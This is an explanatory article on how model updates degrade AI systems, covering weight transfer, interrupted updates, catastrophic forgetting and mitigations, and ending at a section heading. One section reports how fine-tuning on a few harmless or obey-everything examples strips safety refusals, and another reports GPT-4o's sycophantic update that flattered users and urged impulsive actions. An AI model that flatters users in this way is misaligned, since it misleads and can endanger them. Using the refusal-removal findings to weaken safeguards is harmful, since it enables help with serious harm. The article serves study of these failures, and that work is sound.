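# How Model Updates Degrade AI Systems: Forgetting, Partial Overwrites, Checkpoints and Rollback

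## What a model update replaces and where it can fail

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic on them. Training sets the weights, which largely determine how the model responds to a given input. A model update replaces some or all of the weights. Developers update models to correct errors, add skills or newer knowledge, and change tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had five major updates in about its first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

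An update can fail in two ways. It can install all the new weights as intended but make the model worse, or it can stop partway and leave an unfinished training run, a damaged file, or a running system with a mix of old and new weights.

### Weights, layers and tensors

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. In a language model, the first list encodes the text so far, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software stores each layer's weights in rectangular arrays called tensors. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 37,000 tensors in Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. Each of the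 model's 94 layers contains 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each expert has several tensors.

Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so weights from the same point in training fit each other. They may not fit weights from a different point, and a model that mixes the two may not behave like a compromise between the versions.

### How training changes the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is low when the model's outputs match the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. A training step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

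θ ← θ − ηg

θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η (eta) for the learning rate, which scales the step. In *Math for Deep Learning*, Kneusel (2022) writes the rule with W for the weights and adds a second line of the same form for the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. The word "weights" usually covers both. For example, if a weight is 0.800, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.800 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.795. The software then computes a fresh gradient and repeats the update, many thousands of times in a large run.

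Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would take far too much computation, so the software estimates it from a small random batch. The estimate is right on average, and its variance falls as 1/b for a batch of b examples, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* explains. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating in a region around a minimum of the loss. Most large runs use a refinement of the rule, such as Adam, that keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Those averages are the optimizer state, and a run that loses them cannot continue exactly as it would have.

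The gradient g depends only on the examples in the batch. If the batch contains only legal contracts, g gives the direction that improves the model on legal contracts, but the step also changes weights that the model uses for arithmetic and French. Researchers call the resulting loss of older abilities forgetting.

Pre-training runs this procedure from random weights over a vast body of text. Fine-tuning runs it again from the trained weights, on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, most of the weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small set, usually an added component called an adapter. An adapter checkpoint often takes only a few megabytes, according to *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for one of NVIDIA's training tools.

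Reinforcement learning trains the model on text that the model itself produced. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training step makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings may reflect correctness, safety or whether users liked the answer. Because the responses should come from a recent version of the model, the system has to transfer updated weights from the processors that train it to the processors that generate text, in many systems after every step. A single run therefore replaces the weights of a running model many times, which used to happen only occasionally, and most published measurements of how long a replacement takes come from reinforcement learning.

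### What a deployed model needs besides its weights

A language model needs several components besides its weights to answer questions. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns each a number, and the weights work only with the numbering used in training. A configuration file records the number of layers, their sizes and how they fit together. The numerical format sets the number of bits per weight. The common BF16 format uses 16, while FP8 uses 8 and rounds more coarsely. Developers usually add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights and does the arithmetic.

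Changes to any of these can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but on one test in a broader set run later, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line. Anthropic removed it four days after release.

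Numerical formats cause subtler trouble. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one fault to Google's TPU chips, where the model computed next-token probabilities in 16 bits while the compiler moved some of the operations to 32. Different operations could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed another bug, in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and configurations. During the same weeks, a routing error sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

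The model became worse for users in that episode, and Anthropic attributed all of the decline to infrastructure. Complaints that a model has become worse are therefore weak evidence that anyone changed its weights, and a developer who responds by restoring old weights may not fix the problem.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model and deploys it. Training splits the weights across many GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, so that each holds one shard. The software periodically saves a checkpoint. In NVIDIA's tool, this contains the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators and the step schedule. Resuming training requires all of these, but a deployed model needs only the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. The weights alone are usually too large to store conveniently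 in one file. In an example from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to load models, a 7-billion-weight model is split into six files of at most 5 GB each, and an index file maps each weight's name to the file that holds it.

Next, the weights must reach the machines that serve users, either as files or directly from one GPU's memory to another's. *WeightBridge* (2026) points out that the training software and the inference engine differ in how they divide the weights among processors and arrange them inside tensors, so the transfer must convert the layout of each weight. For example, the training software may keep three tensors separate where the inference engine uses one fused tensor. Some systems also change the numerical format. The one in *fabric-lib* (2025) converts BF16 weights on the training GPUs to FP8 weights on the inference GPUs, so the model that serves users runs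 on rounded versions of the trained weights.

Hao and colleagues list seven operations that vLLM performs to install an arriving tensor. It fuses the tensor with its partners, rearranges it, selects the part that the receiving worker needs, slices that part further and copies the slice into a temporary buffer. It then converts the format if necessary and copies the result into the memory the model runs from. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation, a trainer controls the process with one command to start the update, one or more to deliver weights, and one to finish.

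The finishing command matters because the trainer doesn't send every value the model needs. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), which describes weight updates in SGLang, says that in models built like DeepSeek-V3, the engine computes certain attention tensors itself after all the weights have loaded. Until it does, the model is incomplete even if everything the trainer sent is in place.

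The new weights then start handling users' requests. In the LMSYS procedure, the engine pauses, receives the weights in batches, runs post-processing, changes its version number and resumes. The version number is stored separately from the weights, and vLLM has a command that changes it without changing any weights, so engineers cannot use the number to prove which weights are in memory.

An update is complete when every weight it should change has its new value on every processor that runs the model, the engine has computed whatever depends on those weights, and the tokenizer, configuration and format match them. A complete update can deliberately leave some weights unchanged. For instance, the trainer in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) never sends one 95 GiB table, because each engine keeps its own copy.

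### Size and time

A weight in BF16 takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB and one with a trillion takes 2 TB. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (LMSYS, 2026), which would take 5.6 TB in BF16, though its native checkpoint uses a more compact 4-bit format.

Processors, network links and disks transfer 14 GB in small pieces, one after another or in parallel. Between the first piece and the last, the destination holds only part of the new data. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) estimates that the time a replacement takes grows almost in proportion to the size of the model and falls in inverse proportion to bandwidth.

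Engineers have greatly reduced the time an update takes. In a broadcast, a few training processors send full tensors to every receiver, and each receiver discards the parts it does not need. In a direct transfer, many training processors each send specific pieces to the processors that need them. *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool from Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, overwrites the old weights in place.

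| Model | Amount to replace | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | about 1 TB (FP8) | through disk | several minutes | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 TB (FP8) | broadcast | 53 s | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 TB (FP8) | direct transfer | 7.2 s | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2 | 2 TB (BF16) | direct transfer | 7.5 s | Hao and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 scale | 1 trillion weights | direct transfer | 1.3 s | *fabric-lib* |
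| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion weights | in place, thousands of GPUs | about 20 s | *Checkpoint Engine* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | about 260 GB (BF16) | layer by layer | 15–18 s | *FlashNext-RL* |

The hardware and the point at which timing starts differ between rows, so the table does not rank the methods. In the last row's system, sending the data over the network takes only about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. Nearly all of the remaining time goes into gathering, converting and loading the weights, so a faster network would save little time. Hao and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-235B. They reduced the update time from 25 seconds in their first direct-transfer version to 3.5 seconds, mostly by no longer gathering thousands of small tensors one by one.

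Another way to save time is to send only the weights whose values have changed. In the tests in *SparseRL-Sync*, this cut traffic by a factor of 32 to 54 before compression. The patch is correct only if the receiver holds the exact version from which the trainer computed the differences. Applying it to any other version creates a set of weights that no training run produced.

### Four places where an update can stop

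A crashed process, a full disk or an expired time slot on a shared cluster can interrupt an update during training, saving, copying or installing.

If training stops between two steps, the weights are still consistent with each other because they all come from the same step. They have had less training than the developer planned, and only tests can show whether the model is usable. An interruption during saving leaves a checkpoint with parts missing. NVIDIA lists time limits, preemption (the cluster gives the machines to another job) and running out of memory as causes. Its software marks a checkpoint as unfinished until every component is on disk.

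Broadcasting weights requires every machine to act in step, so the whole transfer can fail if one drops out. Direct transfers tolerate such losses better. Hao and colleagues used four copies of a model in a reinforcement-learning run and killed an engine at step 20 and again at step 40. The remaining copies kept running, and each restarted engine received current weights at the next update.

Failures during installation are harder to notice. According to vLLM, if a command that delivers weights fails, the model stays partway through its reload while the server's health check still returns the success code, so monitoring software that looks only at the health check will miss the failure. The engine then rejects the finishing command, and operators must repeat the entire sequence before they let the model generate again.

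### Complete updates that make the model worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT. OpenAI's account mentions no fault in how the update was delivered. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

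The checks before release, including a trial with a small number of users, had mostly gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

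Inspecting the files would not have caught this, because the right weights had arrived. A checksum, a short code computed from a file that shows whether its contents have changed, can confirm only that. To find a harmful but complete update, engineers have to test the particular behaviour that went wrong. An incomplete update is in principle easier to detect, because they can compare what is present with what should be present before the model produces any output, provided they check the memory the model runs from as well as the files on disk. OpenAI could at least identify the reward signals as a possible cause, but forgetting can damage a model even when the new data are sound and the training meets its target.

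## How training on new data damages existing abilities

Forgetting happens because new and old abilities share the same weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, using networks tiny by current standards. Researchers still call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

### The effect of one step on the old loss

Let the old loss be the model's error on tasks it could already do. A step on new data changes the weights by −ηg_new, where g_new is the gradient of the new loss. If the step is small, the old loss changes by approximately

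ΔL_old ≈ −η(g_old · g_new) + ½η²(g_newᵀ H g_new)

In the first term, g_old is the gradient of the old loss, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In the second term, H is the curvature of the old loss, a table of how fast each entry of g_old changes as each weight changes.

If a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients g_new = (3, 1) and g_old = (−2, 1), the dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, and the first term adds 0.5 to the old loss. The step lowers the first weight, but raising it would have reduced the old loss. Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but the reduction in the old loss is too small to offset the increase from the first weight. If the dot product had been positive, the step would have improved the old tasks.

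Now suppose earlier training had brought the old loss to a minimum. Then g_old is zero, so the first term vanishes, but the loss rises in every direction that has curvature. Let H = diag(4, 1), so the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The second term is then ½ × 0.01 × (4 × 3² + 1 × 1²) = 0.185. Training on new data can therefore damage a well-trained ability even when the data do not conflict with it.

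Halving the learning rate quarters this damage, to about 0.046, but training with smaller steps usually takes more of them. A second half-size step in the same direction starts where g_old is no longer zero, so it adds about 0.139 and brings the total back to 0.185. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting only if training ends at different weights, which has to be tested by experiment.

The direction of a step matters as much as its length. A step as long as the one above would add 0.2 to the old loss if it changed only the first weight, and 0.05 if it changed only the second. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the same quadratic expression for a model that is already optimal at some skill, replacing H with the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of curvature. They also calculate that if a skill depends on d directions out of n,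 only about d/n of the squared length of a random step falls along them. In a model with billions of weights and few sensitive directions, a random step should therefore do negligible harm. Fine-tuning often does considerable harm, so its steps cannot be random with respect to the old abilities.

The formula covers one small step of the plain update rule. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient, and a real run takes thousands of steps, so researchers can use the formula to explain how damage arises but not to predict how much a given run will cause. To measure that, they have to test the model before and after the run.

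### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly both before and after an update. It may have got the same 700 right, or lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. A question that goes from right to wrong is a 1→0 transition, and one that goes from wrong to right is a 0→1 transition. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number of 0→1 transitions and the number of 1→0 transitions.

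Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count both the answers that change from right to wrong after training and those that change from wrong to right. They argue that one piece of knowledge can't stand in for another, so remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting a different one. They found that training the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to follow instructions turned 8.0% of answers from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed. In a group of tests labelled Knowledge, however, 23.4% of answers became wrong and 5.1% became right, while in mathematics 6.2% became wrong and 17.8% became right.

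These percentages include a correction for guessing, because most of the tests are multiple-choice. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. Every k − 1 wrong guesses then come with one lucky guess on average. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of lucky guesses is

x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

With four options and 80% accuracy, 20% of the answers are wrong, about 6.7% are lucky, and the model truly knows about 73.3%. That last figure is also the most it could forget. Chance produces a 1→0 transition when a lucky guess before the update gives way to a wrong answer after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by multiplying the share of lucky guesses before by the error rate after:

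F_chance = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the observed share of 1→0 transitions and set any negative result to zero. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of answers turned from right to wrong, F_chance is 0.067 × 0.3 = 0.02, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.) The correction for 0→1 transitions has the same value, so losses minus gains still equal the fall in accuracy unless a negative result was set to zero.

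The correction assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent. A model and its fine-tuned successor probably tend to make the same guesses, which would make the correction too large. But the questions a model has to guess at are harder than average, so its error rate on them after the update is probably higher than the formula assumes. That would make the correction too small.

### Forgetting in published models

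Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pairing a published model with the earlier model its developers had trained it from. They tested the models on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains and let them reason at length before answering. The table gives the corrected shares of all questions that each model lost and gained. A base model has had only pre-training. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through problems in writing before answering.

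| Training | Model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pre-training, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
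| Reasoning, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, three models | 6.0–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, small datasets | s1.1, 7B to 32B | 3.9–7.7 | 6.2–9.1 |
| Reasoning, small datasets | LIMO 32B, two versions | 2.6–3.0 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
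| Reasoning, large datasets | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning, large datasets | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of these models lost less than earlier studies of forgetting suggest, and many gained more than they lost. The worst results came mainly from narrow training on mathematics or code. OpenMath2 lost the correct answers to 28.8% of all questions, more than half of the 54.5% that its starting model could answer without guessing. The OpenThinker models did better, perhaps because their training data covered more subjects, but Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences among models trained on large reasoning datasets.

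INTELLECT-2 is a useful baseline. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed it, since it hardly improved even on the mathematics it was trained on. The models generate each word with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would get some questions right in one run and wrong in the next. A loss of one or two per cent may therefore be noise.

Larger models forgot less, though this is not always clear from the raw numbers. After further training on code, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost correct answers on 6.8% of all questions and the 32-billion-weight version on 6.4%. But the larger model had more correct answers before the training, so it lost about 9% of them, compared with about 13% for the smaller model.

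Some of the measured forgetting is a change in how the models present their answers. When Harmon and colleagues gave the coding models ordinary chat prompts, the models often added a block of code after the answer or put the answer inside one, where the scoring software could miss it. Showing the models a few worked examples first removed much of the apparent loss. Other models answered a multiple-choice question with a number when the instructions asked for a letter. These failures matter to a user who needs a particular format, but they do not mean the model has lost the fact.

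The study also tested model merging as a remedy. Merging averages the weights of the models before and after training:

θ_merged = αθ_before + (1 − α)θ_after

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training is meant to keep both the old knowledge and the new skill. Harmon and colleagues tested this on three 7-billion-weight models, averaging along a straight line and along an arc. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, adding even a small share of the old weights made the trained model worse. Four mixtures of Qwen2.5 and its coding version lost between 6.1% and 13.9% of answers. (The heading of the table reporting these losses names the base model as the comparison, but the maximum possible losses it lists are those of the coding model.) Some OpenThinker3 mixtures repeated words or phrases, usually without reaching an answer. Only OpenThinker-7B improved overall, by a slight amount,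 and it still forgot a moderate amount.

Harmon and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the failures. They merged only two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, and the weights of their pairs may have moved unusually far apart. The result still shows that averaging two working models can produce one that doesn't work.

### Changes that accuracy tests miss

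Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can pick the right answer. They do not show whether it has become terse or has started to ignore instructions. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, count any systematic change that makes a model less useful as forgetting, and sort abilities into three groups:

- CAN is what the model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
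- WILL is what it does by default, including whether it answers at all, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
- HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions, for example keeping to a format, using tools, or remembering commitments over several turns.

Thede and colleagues' test suite draws about 19,300 samples from 28 existing benchmarks. They applied it to seven models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights. All seven had already had instruction tuning, as is usual when a company adapts someone else's model. The researchers trained each one further on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Results are percentage changes from the starting model's score, so they are not comparable with the shares of questions in the table above.

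Training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data raised its score on a standard knowledge test by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but lowered its performance across languages by 16.4%. Testing only knowledge and instruction following would have missed this decline.

The study compared instruction fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a good response to a request, token by token. DPO uses two responses to the same request and trains the model to favor the preferred one over the other more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does.

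Instruction fine-tuning did far more damage. These were some of its effects on Llama and Gemma after training on legal data:

| Ability | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Answering incompletely specified requests | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% |
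| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% |

Qwen changed much less on most of these measures, losing 3.4% in length and 0.9% in coverage, but it was among the models that lost ability in other languages. Llama had the worst multilingual loss, at 29.4%. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from model size.

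When Thede and colleagues applied DPO to the starting models, it mostly caused small losses, although multilingual performance fell by around 9%. Differences in the data might have explained the gap between DPO and instruction fine-tuning, since the instruction set had 60,000 examples and the preference set 126,000. The researchers therefore repeated DPO under matched conditions, and its average loss stayed between 2.4% and 2.8%, compared with 12.66% for instruction fine-tuning.

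That rules out one explanation, but the pattern of losses suggests another, which is that the model was learning to copy its training responses word for word. The largest changes were in length, layout and willingness to answer, which a model picks up when it learns to copy in this way. The answers also became more uniform in length. DPO puts less pressure on the model to copy, because it trains only on the comparison between two responses. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

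Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. Llama's decline in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it.

Other remedies were less successful. Replacing the legal data with Tulu 3, a large general-purpose dataset, worsened some abilities, such as refusing unsafe requests, and improved others, such as keeping to a required format. Thede and colleagues also tried merging the old and new weights, and training with LoRA, an adapter method that limits how freely the weights can change. Both methods reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement in legal work. A developer could adjust this trade-off with either method but could not avoid it.

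Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they count as forgetting may suit a particular use. A law firm, for example, might well prefer an assistant that gives shorter answers. An assistant that has become much more likely to refuse incomplete requests would be harder to defend.

### Erased and unexpressed knowledge

The first round of training may have erased the ability to follow instructions from the weights, or left it there but made the model stop using it. The fact that DPO repaired instruction following does not show which happened, because the 126,000 preference examples were enough to reteach a good deal. A better test is to retrain the model briefly on examples that do not contain the missing knowledge. If the knowledge returns, the weights must still have held it.

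Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran such a test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a new model on the birthdays, birthplaces, employers and other details of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At the start of this training, the gradients for the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, as in the first example with two weights.

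At each stage, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on half of the original questions for a single pass and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not reveal the test answers. The copy taken after the first 150 steps still scored close to 100%, and the copy taken at the end of training scored 96%. Almost all the facts had survived, although the model had stopped giving them in reply to the original questions. The researchers call this spurious forgetting.

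Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, went further and recovered hidden facts without using any old examples. They trained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose attributes were drawn from different lists. For example, hometowns in set A came from one list of cities and those in set B from another. Then they trained it on new people whose attributes all came from B's lists. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The collapse and recovery resemble the stability gap, a sharp early drop that often occurs when training moves to a new task.

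A small mathematical model explains the pattern. It stores each fact as a link between a key, which represents the question, and an answer. Questions such as "Where does this person come from?" have similar keys whoever the person is. If any two keys overlap by about α, correcting one new fact also moves the internal state for every old fact by about α times the correction. When all the new answers come from the same list, the corrections push in a similar direction, and the old facts shift together towards that list. The model then answers questions about A with answers from B's list. But the old facts keep their positions relative to each other. Even when accuracy on A was at its lowest, the small model usually ranked the right answer first among the answers on A's list.

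The recovery depends on normalization, an operation in language models that rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does little harm to the new facts until the model has learned them individually. From then on the shift interferes with them too, and further training reduces it, which also makes the old facts retrievable again. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the small model, the collapse became permanent. The slow decline at the end has a different cause, which does erase knowledge. Each new fact also moves each old fact a little in its own direction, and these changes build up without cancelling.

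The researchers then tested the explanation on language models. They took a model trained on the invented biographies and subtracted the average shift from its scores for possible answers. Recall of set A became almost perfect, leaving only the slow decline. They also trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts and tracked real facts that it had answered correctly before. The model lost the old facts and then recovered them when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. It never recovered them when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not remove it.

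Even in that case, most of the old facts were still in the weights. Palit and colleagues restored most of the facts by removing the single strongest pattern from the total change to each weight matrix. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

The two studies give good evidence that much of what looks like forgetting facts is a failure to express them, because Zheng and colleagues tested recovery on questions the retraining had not covered, and Palit and colleagues intervened on the suspected cause. The evidence is strongest for invented biographies, where the researchers control everything the model has learned. It is weaker for OLMo 2 1B, which is a single small model, and as Palit and colleagues note, their two kinds of new facts differed in more ways than the one they were studying. The difference between losing a fact and failing to express it is also a matter of degree,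 since hidden facts continue to erode as training goes on.

A user gets a wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or erased, but the two cases need different repairs. A developer may be able to restore hidden knowledge with brief retraining, but needs the old data or an old checkpoint to recover erased knowledge.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless data could weaken these refusals, and newer models still have the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-aligned models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but afterwards they did so for up to 85.7%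 of them in the worst case. Accuracy on a science test fell by about 10%, so a developer who checked only ordinary skills would have seen a modest decline.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both became substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. *CapTrack* reports smaller changes. After DPO, refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen. The size of the loss evidently depends on the model, the data and the method, and 85.7% is the highest of these results.

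A common explanation is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights against the safety training. This corresponds to the first term of the formula for the old loss. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by training on the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, and a random set. All three sets did comparable damage. Conflict may make the damage worse, but filtering out the conflicting examples would not have protected these models.

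Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how fine-tuning can damage safety even when the two don't conflict at first. They assume that safety depends on a few high-curvature directions in weight space and that the first fine-tuning steps avoid them. As training continues, the curvature of the new loss bends the path of the weights towards those directions. The distance moved along them grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Early in training, doubling the number of steps could multiply the damage by 16. This would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail suddenly. The proof requires specific conditions on the curvature, and its main version assumes that the starting model is perfectly optimal at the skill in question, which no real model is.

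Guo and colleagues report measurements that only partly fit this theory. They also found that safety depends on few directions, but safety training had made the curvature about a hundred times smaller across most layers. The curvature rose again during the harmless fine-tuning, by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for the science task. In their account, the new training brings back the sharp curvature that makes refusals fragile, whereas Springer and colleagues assume it is there from the start.

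Training often restores a model's refusals as quickly as it removes them. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with a few safety examples. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut unsafe answers by 50%, with no change to the weights.

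These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the biography experiments. Refusing is a simple behaviour with similar wording each time, so ten examples might teach it from scratch. A model with no safety training might also continue a refusal that someone else had started. Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence by converting the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words. In the damaged model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The model still produced a signal to refuse, but the new training had left it too weak to determine the answer.

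## Methods that limit forgetting and where they fail

### Lowering the learning rate

The easiest way to limit forgetting is to train with smaller steps. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. The examples were about 10,000 patient notes, each with a clinical calculation to perform. In the table, general ability is the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. All figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

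| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on all weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Token reweighting (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

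With ordinary SFT, the higher learning rate raised the medical task score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting used that rate or a higher one, so part of the forgetting they measured may have come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If training must improve the new task by a fixed amount Δ, the general loss rises by at most

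k₁Δ + k₂Δ²s

where s is the effective size of a step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first stays however slowly the developer trains, which fits the finding that a low rate did not always prevent forgetting.

Both constants depend mainly on hard tokens, those the model gives a low probability. Lin and colleagues' method, TALR, therefore multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's current probability. With τ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01. As the model learns, hard tokens become more probable and gain weight.

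At the higher learning rate, TALR raised general ability by 12 points and lowered the medical score by less than 2. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate did much better, scoring 69.2% on general ability and nearly the same on the medical task. TALR's reweighting is therefore mostly useful when a developer needs the higher rate for some other reason. Lin and colleagues could not test larger models.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a narrower filter, which excludes tokens from training if the model assigns them a low probability because it confidently predicts a different token. This almost eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks used. The drawback is that correcting a model's confident mistakes requires training on those tokens.

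### Replaying old data

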